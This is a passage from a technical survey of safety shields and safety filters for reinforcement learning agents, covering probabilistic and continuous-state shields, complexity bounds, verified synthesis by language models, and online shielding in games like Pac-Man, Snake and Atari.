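Let *r*ₕ(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe, and 0 if *s* is safe and *h* = 0. In all other cases,

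*r*ₕ(*s*) = min over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *r*ₕ₋₁(*s*′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. The sum for a particular action is that action's risk. An algorithm can compute these values for one step, then two steps, and so on up to *h*, in time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

In the delivery drone's cell 4A, for example, flying east always hits a building. Suppose flying north hits one with probability 5%. Then *r*₁(4A) = 0.05. If flying east from 3A leads to 4A with probability 95%, the move's risk over two steps is at least 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. A shield with a limit of 3% forbids this move, and so does one that allows no risk.

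In the article's demonstration with a 5% chance of drift, each shield had a horizon of 20 steps and a limit of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone kept only slightly further from the walls than it did without a shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with a limit of 0.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the whole run

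The shield permits an action if the agent could act safely enough afterwards, but it doesn't make the agent do so. More than 3% of flights can therefore crash even with a limit of 0.03.

Suppose a drone comes to four short cuts in a row. Each causes a crash with probability 6%, and each has a detour without any risk. The shield's limit on crash risk is 10%. At each short cut, the lowest achievable risk if the drone takes it is 6%, because the drone could take the detours from then on. The shield therefore permits the short cut every time. If the drone takes all four short cuts, it crashes with probability 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%. With twenty short cuts, the probability is about 71%.

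The shield could instead permit only one short cut per run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses this option but rejects it because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived, so a drone that came through its first short cut safely could not take a second. A limit on the whole run requires this restriction, though it may seem arbitrary.

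In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) described a shield that permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest available action. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the minimum risk. This rule always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, even where every action is dangerous. They acknowledged that a series of bad choices can still cause harm with high probability. They also considered assuming the worst possible later choices, which would give a firmer guarantee but could leave the agent with no permitted action.

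They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, using a horizon of ten steps and estimating the ghosts' behaviour from observations. With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose from 4% to 40%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. The ghosts could encircle the agent, and the ten-step horizon was too short to prevent that.

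In a second test, a forklift had to avoid other vehicles in a warehouse. Shielding it only at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%.

### Why no shield permits exactly the safe policies

A shield for absolute safety can permit every safe policy and no unsafe one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-state counterexample to prove that this is impossible in general when the permitted probability of harm is strictly between 0 and 1.

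Suppose a fair coin sends an agent into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe exit and an unsafe one, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50%. A policy that uses the unsafe exit only in the left room meets the limit, and so does one that uses it only in the right room. A policy that uses it in both rooms always causes harm.

Suppose the coin sends the agent left and the agent chooses the unsafe exit. This run doesn't show what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the choice, it interferes with the first policy, which is safe. If the shield permits the choice, it must block the unsafe exit in the right room, and then it interferes with the second policy, which is also safe. The shield interferes with a safe policy either way because the limit applies to all possible runs together and the shield observes only one.

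Heck and colleagues define two shields that handle the unobserved branches in opposite ways.

The **optimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches it didn't reach. It adds up the risk taken so far and restricts the agent to the safest actions when the next choice would exceed the limit. For the drone with four short cuts, the first adds 6% and the second would add 0.94 × 6%, or 5.6%. The total would exceed 10%, so the shield permits only one short cut. This works because the drone's path has no other branches. The shield never blocks a safe policy, but it can permit an unsafe one. In the example with two rooms, each unsafe exit adds only 50%, so the shield permits both and the agent comes to harm.

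The **pessimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have done the most dangerous thing on every other branch and may do so in every later step. It always keeps the whole run within the limit, but it is very restrictive. It forbids the drone's first three short cuts, because later choices could still take the total above 10%, and permits only the fourth. It also forbids both unsafe exits. In the experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no risk.

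A compromise is to decide in advance which risks to permit, for instance the unsafe exit in the left room only. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot permit any further policy without exceeding the limit. Most environments have many saturated shields, and no known algorithm computes one directly. Their practical method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a record of the agent's choices. It permits each choice if even the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order matters because an early addition can use up the permitted risk that a more useful one would have needed.

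The shield can also grow during learning, but only between episodes. If it grew during an episode, it would permit the unsafe exit in whichever room the coin selected, and the overall risk would again be 100%.

In one test, a drone trained only for reward had a 24% risk of crashing, and the limit was 20%. The experiment compared three shields:

| Shield | Share of choices permitted | Risk of a crash |
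|---|---|---|
| no risk tolerated | 21% | 0% |
| limit on the risk added by each action | 100% | 24% |
| grown between episodes | 54% | 16% |

The growing shield could still check at least 700 choices per second. In most tests, either it or its counterpart built from recorded data was the most permissive shield that met the limit.

These results assume that the builder knows the exact transition probabilities. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow for errors in these probabilities and also limit the risk over the whole run. The theorem implies that these shields must block some safe policies in some environments.

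### Dividing continuous states into cells

A drone's location and speed vary continuously, so no finite table can list all its states. A builder can divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as one position in a safety game. The agent chooses an action, and the opponent then picks any cell that the action could lead to from *some* state in the current cell.

The grid is then a sound abstraction, so an action that is safe for a cell is safe for every state in that cell. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) proved this, and *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) built on the result.

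The converse does not hold, because a coarse grid lets the opponent combine movements that no real system could make in sequence. Brorholt and colleagues describe an object that circles an obstacle at a constant distance and never hits it. On a coarse square grid, a cell near the obstacle contains some states from which the object moves into an unsafe cell, so the algorithm marks the whole cell as unsafe. It then marks the neighbouring cells as unsafe for the same reason, until no safe cell is left. Smaller cells solve the problem, but their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

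Brorholt and colleagues instead change the grid's coordinates to the object's angle and its distance from the centre. The distance never changes along the orbit, so no cell further out can lead to an unsafe one, and even a coarse grid works.

Another of their examples is a bouncing ball. The agent can hit the ball downwards when it is at least 4 metres high, and must keep it bouncing with as few hits as possible. A grid of heights and velocities needed 520,000 cells. In free fall, the ball's energy, *mgp* + *mv*²/2 for mass *m*, gravity *g*, height *p* and velocity *v*, stays constant. A ball at rest at 8 metres has the same energy as one that passes 4 metres at 8.9 metres per second. A grid of energies and velocities needed only 650 cells, and the time to compute the shield fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

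For a simulated satellite, polar coordinates reduced the number of cells from 176,400 to 27,300. For a pole balanced on a cart, the researchers knew of no useful constant quantity. They computed a rough shield for three steps, fitted a curve to its boundaries and measured states relative to that curve, which reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400. In all three examples, the learner that performed best had a shield computed in the new coordinates.

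The proof requires the game to include every possible transition between cells, and finding them all rigorously can be very slow. For the bouncing ball, a method guaranteed to cover every transition took 41 hours. The 19-minute version tried sample points in each cell, so it can miss transitions. The guarantee also covers only the moments when the controller acts, so a fast object could in principle pass through a thin obstacle between two of those moments.

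### Requirements that compare numbers

A grid is unnecessary if the continuous quantities appear only in comparisons. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, compute shields for an extension of LTL in which comparisons such as *y* ≤ *x* take the place of atomic propositions. In their main example, the environment chooses a whole number *x* and the agent answers with a whole number *y*. At every step, two rules apply:

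- If *x* < 10, then *y* must be greater than 9 in the next step.
- If *x* ≥ 10, then *y* must be at most *x* in the same step.

The agent can always meet both rules by choosing 10, so the requirement is realizable. To find all the permitted choices, the algorithm replaces the comparisons *x* < 10, *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ *x* with three propositions. It then works out which combinations of them the agent can bring about. There are infinitely many values of *x*, but they fall into three cases:

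- If *x* is at least 10, *y* can satisfy *y* > 9, *y* ≤ *x* or both.
- If *x* is 9, *y* satisfies exactly one of the two.
- If *x* is less than 9, *y* satisfies either one or neither, since it can also lie between *x* and 9.

The result is an ordinary LTL formula, for which existing tools can compute a winning region.

During a run, a solver turns the permitted combinations back into numbers. For example, if *x* was 5 in the previous step and is 10 now, and the agent proposes 11, the shield outputs 10, the only integer that is greater than 9 and at most 10. When several numbers are legal, the solver can pick the one closest to the agent's proposal. On 13 test specifications, the shield took about 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method by Wu and colleagues.

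This shield does not need to approximate the numbers. The method works for any kind of arithmetic in which an algorithm can decide formulas of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …". Checking realizability first is important for continuous outputs too, because a filter that picks the nearest legal output without this check might later reach a step where no output is legal.

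However, each comparison uses values from a single step. A physical law such as "the next water level is the current level plus the inflow" relates two steps, so the builder cannot write it directly. The method is therefore better for setting limits on signals than for describing a drone's flight dynamics.

### Safety filters from control engineering

Control engineers also place a safety mechanism between a controller and a physical system, and three kinds are common. Heck and colleagues describe shields as a counterpart to these mechanisms.

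A **Simplex architecture** pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted backup, and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Model predictive shielding applies a similar idea to learned policies. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each action. The system predicts the next state under the learned policy's action, then simulates the backup policy from there for *N* steps. If the backup brings the agent safely to rest, the system executes the learned action. Otherwise, it executes the backup's action. Every executed action therefore leaves the agent in a state from which the backup can bring it safely to rest.

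Model predictive shielding simulates only one sequence of actions per decision instead of solving a game, so it can handle states with many continuous dimensions. But Banerjee and colleagues assume that the environment has no randomness and that the simulator predicts it exactly. The backup policy may also hinder the task, for example by stopping in front of an obstacle that the agent could drive around. They therefore use a planner to search for a better recovery that leaves the agent where the backup policy can still keep it safe. On 13 benchmarks, their system intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% more reward. A longer planning horizon brings the recovery closer to the best possible one, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the horizon.

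A **control barrier function** assigns each state a number *h*, which is at least 0 in the states where the system must stay. For a robot that drives towards a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall. The filter permits only control inputs for which

d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the wall, the more slowly it may approach. With α = 0.5 per second, its top speed towards the wall is 5 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres and 1 metre per second at 2 metres, so it never hits the wall. If the policy asks for more, the filter applies the nearest permitted speed. The engineer must know the equations of motion and find a function for which a permitted input always exists. For a robot that sets its speed directly, this is easy. For one that needs time to brake, the distance alone isn't enough.

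Barrier functions can also enforce deadlines. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) considers a drone that must regularly visit a charging station on a moving vehicle. The barrier function is the time left minus the longest time the drone could need to reach the station. Suppose the station is 200 metres away and can move at 1 metre per second, and the deadline is in 60 seconds. The drone flies at 10 metres per second, but wind can slow it to 8. The station could be up to 260 metres away by the deadline, so the drone may need 260/8 = 32.5 seconds, which leaves 27.5 seconds for exploring. When the spare time reaches zero, a safety filter makes the drone fly to the station. The guarantee assumes known limits on the wind and the vehicle's speed, and a drone that can change its velocity instantly in any direction.

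A **reachability-based filter** uses a continuous version of a safety game, in which the opponent chooses disturbances within known bounds. The filter lets the policy act freely inside the winning region and takes over at the boundary.

| Method | What the builder must supply | Where the system stays |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, model predictive shielding | a backup controller and a way to predict whether it will work | states from which this backup works |
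| control barrier function | equations of motion and a suitable function *h* | states where *h* is at least 0 |
| reachability-based filter | equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | the largest set in which the system can remain safe |

The first two methods can forbid safe actions that a better backup or another function *h* might have allowed. The reachability-based filter avoids this in principle, but it usually computes the set on a grid, so the number of cells grows in the same way. All three methods need an accurate measurement of the current state.

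### When the sensors do not reveal the state

A robot often sees only part of its surroundings. In a partially observable MDP, each observation may fit several states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues therefore base the shield on the set of all states consistent with the observations and actions so far.

Suppose a robot could be in either of two cells, and one of them has a pit to the east. The shield forbids driving east, even if the robot is almost certainly in the other cell. If the robot then observes a wall that exists only near the other cell, only one possible state remains and the shield can permit the move.

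The positions of the game are now sets of states, and the shield permits an action if every set it could lead to is winning. Computing the winning sets requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. If the agent only has to avoid harm, the model may contain transitions that the real environment lacks, as with any sound abstraction. But the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly if the shield must also keep a goal reachable, because the only route to the goal in the model could depend on a transition that doesn't exist.

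Carr and colleagues tested such shields in six small grid-based tasks. The table gives the average number of violations for one learning algorithm trained for 5,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield | 0 | 0 |
| shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The gradual removal worked surprisingly well, but it gives no guarantee, and the five remaining violations could be unacceptable in a real system. Without a shield, telling the learner which states were possible also helped it learn but did not make it safe, because this information describes the past, not the consequences of the next action.

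In one task, the agent had to reach a door without being caught by a faster robot, and could scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked it from moving south or east because the other robot might have been there. The agent scanned, which reduced the number of positions the other robot could be in. The shield barely changed the agent's reward, since it seldom blocked anything and the moves it blocked would rarely have led to a collision.

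### The gap left by a perception network

Building even this kind of shield requires knowing which observations are possible in each state. That is hard to establish if the observations come from a neural network that labels camera images.

Suppose the network labels the road ahead of a car as either "person" or "clear". If the model rules out the label "clear" when a person is present, the shield will wrongly treat the road as clear whenever the network misses someone, and may let the car drive on. If the model allows "clear" in every state, it is sound, but the label carries no information, so the shield may never let the car move.

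A builder could instead use the network's measured error rate in a probabilistic shield, but the result depends on whether the errors are independent. If the network misses 1% of people and its errors are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is one in a million. But a network that misses a person because of an unusual coat will probably miss them in the next two images as well, so the probability of three misses could stay close to 1%. Solving the game more precisely doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about the network and the images it will receive.

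### Several agents

In all the models so far, other vehicles and robots belong to the environment. If a builder controls several learning agents, a centralised shield can observe all of them and treat their combined actions as a single move. The result is an ordinary safety game with the usual guarantee, provided that the shield can communicate reliably with every agent.

Decentralised shielding gives each agent its own shield, which may have access only to that agent's observations. Suppose two drones approach a gap that only one can pass through. A centralised shield can let either drone enter and forbid only both entering at once. Separate shields that cannot communicate need a fixed rule about which drone waits. They must hold that drone back even when the other does not intend to enter, much as a shield for the two rooms must fix in advance which unsafe exit to permit.

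*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have built both centralised and decentralised shields. It also reports that most verification problems for distributed systems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Where this applies to decentralised shields, a method must either restrict the systems it accepts or sometimes fail to find a shield that exists.

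## How the cost grows with the number of states, and what reduces it

An algorithm that is certain to find a shield if one exists may still need more time or memory than any computer has. Solving a safety game takes time linear in the size of the game graph, so the difficulty comes from the graph's size, which grows with both the requirement and the environment, for different reasons.

### Growth from the requirement

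Suppose a manager issues approval codes of *n* bits during a session, and at the end the customer quotes one code. The refund agent must accept the code exactly if the manager issued it. An LTL formula can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit:

F(*quote* ∧ *accept*) ↔ F(*issue* ∧ (*b*₁ ↔ F(*quote* ∧ *b*₁)) ∧ … ∧ (*b*ₙ ↔ F(*quote* ∧ *b*ₙ)))

Here *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ are the bits of the code in the current step. Each extra bit adds only one short term to the formula. But a controller has to remember which of the 2ⁿ possible codes the manager has issued, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of issued codes. For ten-bit codes, the controller needs 2¹⁰²⁴ states, a number with 309 digits.

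Doubly exponential growth like this is the worst case for LTL. Pnueli and Rosner proved that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, so an algorithm can always finish within that bound, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better on the hardest formulas. The two exponentials come from the two steps of the usual translation. The first step builds a nondeterministic automaton that tracks which parts of the formula still have to come true, and a formula with *n* parts has up to 2ⁿ combinations of them. The second step builds a deterministic automaton that tracks which states the first automaton could be in, which adds the second exponential.

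Shields rarely need such formulas. The automaton for "no refund before an approval" has three states, and the rules for the water tank's valve need only six.

### Growth from the environment

The environment is usually the bigger problem for a learned agent. A model needs a state for every combination of its variables' values, so the number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. The figures in the table are based on dividing each variable into 100 intervals and processing a million cells per second.

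| Variables | Cells | Time to visit each cell once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 billion years |

A drone that moves in three dimensions has six variables, three for position and three for speed. If the shield must also account for the drone's tilt and rotation, there are twelve. The total number of states is the number of cells multiplied by the number of states in the requirement's automaton, and the program has to examine every transition between them.

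### Worst-case bounds

The bounds for different kinds of synthesis are hard to compare directly because some kinds take a finished game graph as input and others take a formula.

| Problem | Measure of size | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| safety game | states and transitions of the graph | linear time |
| GR(1) game | states of the graph | quadratic number of operations on sets of states |
| parity game | positions and priorities | quasi-polynomial time |
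| LTLf synthesis | length of the formula | doubly exponential time |
| LTL synthesis | length of the formula | doubly exponential time |

With *k* true-or-false signals, the graph in the first three rows can have 2ᵏ states, so GR(1) synthesis can still take exponential time in the number of signals. That is far better than the doubly exponential worst case for LTL, and is the main reason to write a specification in GR(1) form. LTLf has the same worst case as LTL, but its automata for finite traces are easier to make deterministic.

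*Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gave the first algorithm for parity games with a quasi-polynomial bound, which lies between polynomial and exponential. For *n* positions and *d* priorities, its running time is at most proportional to about *n* to the power (log₂ *d* + 6), so doubling the number of priorities adds only one to the exponent. In 2022, Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues still described a polynomial algorithm as out of reach.

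*Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) presents an algorithm with a polynomial bound, *n*²(*n* + *m*) for a parity game with *n* positions and *m* moves. The result does not seem to be generally accepted, since *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (October 2026) still describes parity games as having quasi-polynomial algorithms.

There has been more progress on related games, including mean-payoff games, in which every move has a numerical reward and the players compete over the long-run average. The complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to his index of the release, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), one group of manuscripts gives quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

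*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (November 2026) addresses games with a fixed number of random positions. Every parity game translates into a mean-payoff game without random positions, so a polynomial algorithm that covers this case would also solve parity games in polynomial time.

A polynomial algorithm for parity games would change little for someone building a shield. Safety games already have a linear algorithm, and an LTL formula can still produce a parity game of doubly exponential size, which even a polynomial algorithm could not solve quickly. Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and Mogavero (2025) also point out that the games designed to slow some common parity-game solvers are not relevant in practice.

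### What synthesis tools can solve

Results from the annual competition SYNTCOMP are a better guide to the difficulty of typical specifications than worst-case bounds are. Its 2025 track for LTL synthesis had 1,586 specifications, and each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each one. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297. SemML, which also translates formulas into automata and games but uses machine learning to guide its search, solved 1,295.

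Large language models have since overtaken both. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues had two of them, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write circuits for the same specifications. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives the specification, without comments or names that could hint at the solution. It writes a circuit in Verilog, a standard language for hardware design. If it believes that the specification is unrealizable, it writes a strategy for the environment instead.
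2. Software translates the Verilog code into a form that a model checker can read.
3. The model checker either proves that the circuit meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which is an execution that violates it.
4. The model receives the counterexample and repairs its circuit, which then goes back to step 2.

The table gives the number of specifications solved after up to two repairs.

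| System | No repair | Up to one repair | Up to two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | – | – |
| SemML | 1,295 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

Most of the models' success depends on reasoning at length. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications. At its highest reasoning setting, it used an average of about 6,900 reasoning tokens per specification and took about four minutes on a difficult one.

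#### Why the accepted circuits are correct

A language model can make mistakes, but the loop accepts a circuit only after the model checker has proved that it meets the specification for every possible input sequence. The guarantee therefore depends on the checker, the translation software and the specification, not on how the model produced the circuit.

The same reasoning applies to unrealizable specifications. If the checker proves that an environment strategy defeats every possible response, no controller can satisfy the specification. GPT-5.5's 1,392 solutions without repairs included 752 such strategies. But if the model finds neither a circuit nor a strategy, the builder learns nothing about whether the specification is realizable.

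Checking a circuit is also much easier than finding one. Checking takes polynomial memory in the worst case, while synthesis takes doubly exponential time. Checking can still be slow, and many of the unsolved cases ended because the checker reached its ten-minute limit, so some of those circuits may be correct.

One benchmark shows how a model can avoid the large automata. A device has 27 clients and must report "all finished" only after every client has signalled since the last report. An automaton that lists its states one by one needs a state for every set of clients, or about 134 million states. The Verilog circuit stores the same information in 27 bits and takes fewer than 20 lines. The best conventional tools solved the largest versions of 19 of 57 such adjustable specifications, while Gemini solved 38 on average and GPT-5.5 solved 41.

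Schmitt and colleagues also asked for circuits that work for any number of clients. No algorithm can check this in general, so they tested particular numbers. Without feedback, the models passed the tests for about 35 of the 57 specifications, but passing does not prove that a circuit works for untested numbers.

In another experiment, Gemini first translated an English description into a formula and then wrote a circuit. On average, about 34 of the 57 circuits provably met Gemini's formula, but only 26 of these also provably met the formula the researchers intended.

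#### What this means for shields

The SYNTCOMP results do not show that language models can build shields for learned agents. The benchmarks describe circuits and their signals rather than a robot's surroundings, and their specifications already state every assumption about the environment. A solution also needs only one strategy, whereas building a maximally permissive shield requires finding all the states from which the agent can win.

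A similar method could still work for shields. A language model would propose a set of safe states, and a checker would confirm that each state has an action that keeps the agent inside the set whatever the environment does. A set that passed would give a valid shield, though it might forbid more than necessary. Schmitt and colleagues did not test this.

### Storing sets of states as formulas

The 27-bit circuit is compact because nobody had to list its states. A symbolic algorithm for solving games also avoids listing states, by storing a set of them as a formula such as "at least one client has not finished". This formula involves only 27 bits but covers 134,217,727 of the possible sets of clients. When the algorithm works backwards from failure, a few operations on formulas can add millions of losing states at once.

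A common format for such formulas is the binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one bit after another and stores identical parts only once. During a run, a shield can check whether a state is in the winning region by following one path through the graph, with at most one test per bit.

The drawback is that the size of a BDD is hard to predict. Suppose two robots collide if they are in the same cell, and a 20-bit number identifies each robot's cell. If the BDD tests the first bit of both numbers, then the second bit of both, and so on, it needs about 60 nodes. If it tests all the bits of the first number before any of the second, it needs a separate branch for every value of the first number, which takes about 3 million nodes.

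Software can search for a good variable order, but some functions have none. The middle bit of the product of two numbers needs an exponentially large BDD in every order, and equations of motion often contain products. Probabilities can also make a diagram large, because a diagram that stores a different risk for every state has few identical parts to share.

### Leaving out variables

Removing a variable often takes less computation than storing it efficiently. Going from six variables to three reduces the trillion cells to a million. Alshiekh and colleagues relied heavily on removing variables in their early experiments. Their shield for the submarine game, for instance, ignored most of what is on the screen.

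A variable is safe to leave out if it does not affect whether the agent can meet the requirement. If it does, a sound model must allow every value the variable could have at each step, which can make the shield useless.

For example, a robot's speed affects whether it can stop before a wall. If the builder leaves out the speed, the opponent in the game can choose the top speed at every step, even just after the robot has braked. The opponent can then drive the robot into the wall from any distance, so no shield exists. The builder could avoid this by assuming the robot always moves slowly, but the shield would then fail whenever the robot moved fast.

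### Splitting the problem

A builder can also divide one large game into several small ones. Suppose a robot shares a building with four vehicles, and each of the five can be in any of 200 places. The full game has 200⁵, or 320 billion, combinations of positions. A game with the robot and one vehicle has 40,000. If the vehicles behave alike, the builder can solve this smaller game once, look up the result for each vehicle, and permit only the actions that are safe with respect to all four.

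Jansen and colleagues used this shortcut for Pac-Man. They computed the risk from a single ghost in advance and combined the results for several ghosts during play.

Solving small games separately can miss dangers that arise only in combination. If vehicles approach a robot from both ends of a corridor, the robot could escape either one alone by driving away from it. The corridor therefore counts as safe in each vehicle's game, although the robot is trapped.

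The rules "no refund before an approval" and "pay a refund in the step after promising one" interact in the same way. Separate shields would each let the agent promise a refund before the approval arrives, and only the combined game shows that this promise is a mistake.

The small games are still useful as a first step. A state that is losing in one of them is also losing in the full game, because extra rules or opponents never make the agent's task easier. The builder can discard those states and solve the full game only on the rest. This gives the exact answer, but it saves little work if most states remain after the first step.

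### Computing the shield during the run

Most states of a large model never occur in a particular run. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute a shield only for the states the agent could reach soon.

The test of this approach used a two-player version of Snake, played in a maze of corridors. A snake chooses a direction only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield builds a small MDP that covers the next crossing and the following *h* steps. The MDP includes every route the other snake might take, with probabilities from a model of that snake's behaviour. A model checker then computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision for each direction, and the shield blocks the directions that are too risky. If the other snake makes a choice in the meantime, the shield can update its results.

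The computation time depended mainly on the horizon *h*:

- Up to 17 steps, all 200 measured computations took less than a second.
- At 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest computation took about 3 seconds.
- Close to 30 steps, the average was over 10 seconds, and the slowest computations took minutes.

For comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a map of similar size, with a horizon of only 10 steps. The comparison is rough because the games and computers differed, but it still shows how much computation a builder can save by ignoring states that never occur.

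The small models can also become very large. In the worst case, the number of states is proportional to *h* · *l*ᵃ · *l*ᵇ, where *h* is the horizon, *l* is the length of the snakes, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of crossings that the two snakes can reach within the horizon. For snakes of length 10, a horizon of 15 and three crossings each, the formula gives 15 million. With four crossings each, it gives 1.5 billion. Each additional snake multiplies the result by another power of *l*.

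A simple Q-learning agent that trained with the shield never lost a game through a collision during training. It won 96 of 100 games afterwards, compared with 54 for an agent that had trained without a shield.

Computing the shield during the run has two main disadvantages. There is no guaranteed limit on how long a computation takes, so the agent must be able to wait for a late result. This is possible for a warehouse robot at a crossing, but not for a fixed-wing aircraft in flight. The shield also checks only *h* steps ahead, so it may let the agent enter a place it cannot later escape. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring crossings.

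The computation also has to continue for as long as anyone uses the agent. In a test with a neural network that had learned to play aggressively, an agent trained with a shield won 698 of 1,000 games without it, while an agent that had never had a shield won 870. With a shield in place, both won just over 900.

### Looking a few steps ahead in Atari games

An online shield of this kind still needs a model of the rules. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) replaced that model with the game's emulator, which can run a sequence of actions and then return to the state it was in before.

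They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as "the duck avoids cars" in the road-crossing game Freeway. They then tested six agents trained with well-known deep reinforcement learning methods. The games vary only in a random delay at the start, so running an agent once for each possible delay covers every possible run.

All six agents violated 24 of the properties. Only four properties held for all six agents, and even random play satisfies those more than half the time. Some agents avoided dying in games that people find hard, yet many violated simple rules such as "don't walk out of bounds". Evidently, the agents could get a high average score without following these rules.

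The shield tries every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps, then picks the action the agent rates highest among those that lead only to safe outcomes within that limit. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), looking five steps ahead was enough to make every agent satisfy all the simple properties without further training. It also made agents consistently satisfy some difficult properties that they had previously satisfied in most runs but not all.

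The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three possible actions, there are 243 sequences of five steps. With the joystick's full set of 18 actions, there are 1.9 million. One property for the game Bowling would require looking hundreds of frames ahead. Even with three actions, there are about 5 × 10^47 sequences of 100 steps.

A game solver finds distant consequences by working backwards and storing one result per state, so it doesn't re-examine a state for every sequence that leads there. Bounded lookahead doesn't need to store a result for every state, but it misses any danger beyond its lookahead limit.

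*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a way to look further ahead without an emulator that can rewind the environment. A neural network learns to predict what happens next, and the shield tests actions in these predictions. Other networks estimate the danger beyond the last predicted step. If the shield predicts a violation, a backup policy trained for safety takes over. However, the shield relies on several learned components, and the paper gives only probabilistic bounds on how accurately the shield predicts violations.

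### From published models to robots and software

The shields for the cooking game Overcooked-AI are large compared with others that researchers have computed in advance. Their largest game graph has 2.2 million states, about as many as the cells in a grid that divides each of three variables into 130 intervals.

A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds. Dividing each of these into 100 intervals gives 10²⁸ cells. All fourteen variables can affect whether the arm hits someone, so leaving some out would make the shield much stricter. Treating each joint separately would miss collisions that depend on how the joints move together. For such systems, safety filters from control engineering, which check one backup manoeuvre or one barrier function at a time, are more practical than a complete table.

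A software agent's environment can have even more states. If the agent can change or leave alone each of 100 files, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, even ignoring the files' contents. But the computation needed to build a shield depends on how much of the environment the requirement involves. "No refund before an approval" needs three states, however large the company's database is.

A rule such as "never send one customer's data to another" needs far more states, because the shield must track which records the agent has read. For 1,000 records, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. If the rule can be checked separately for each record, 1,000 automata with a few states each are enough. The harder task is then recognising a record after the agent has paraphrased it.

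## Verifying or training the network instead of shielding it

A builder who can't compute a shield, or has no time to run one before every action, can work on the policy itself. They can verify the trained network, which means proving that its own choices meet the requirement, or they can turn the requirement into a reward and train the network on it. Neither approach adds a component at runtime, but a proof about one network doesn't apply to the next version, and training gives guarantees only under assumptions about the environment.

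### Turning a trained policy into a Markov chain

An MDP leaves open which action the agent takes in each state. Once a deterministic policy π settles that, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain with the transition probabilities

*P*π(*s*, *s*′) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*))

A probabilistic model checker can compute how likely an event is in such a chain. To build the chain, a program starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, and adds every state that action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. It follows only the actions the policy would take, so it may need only a small part of the MDP.

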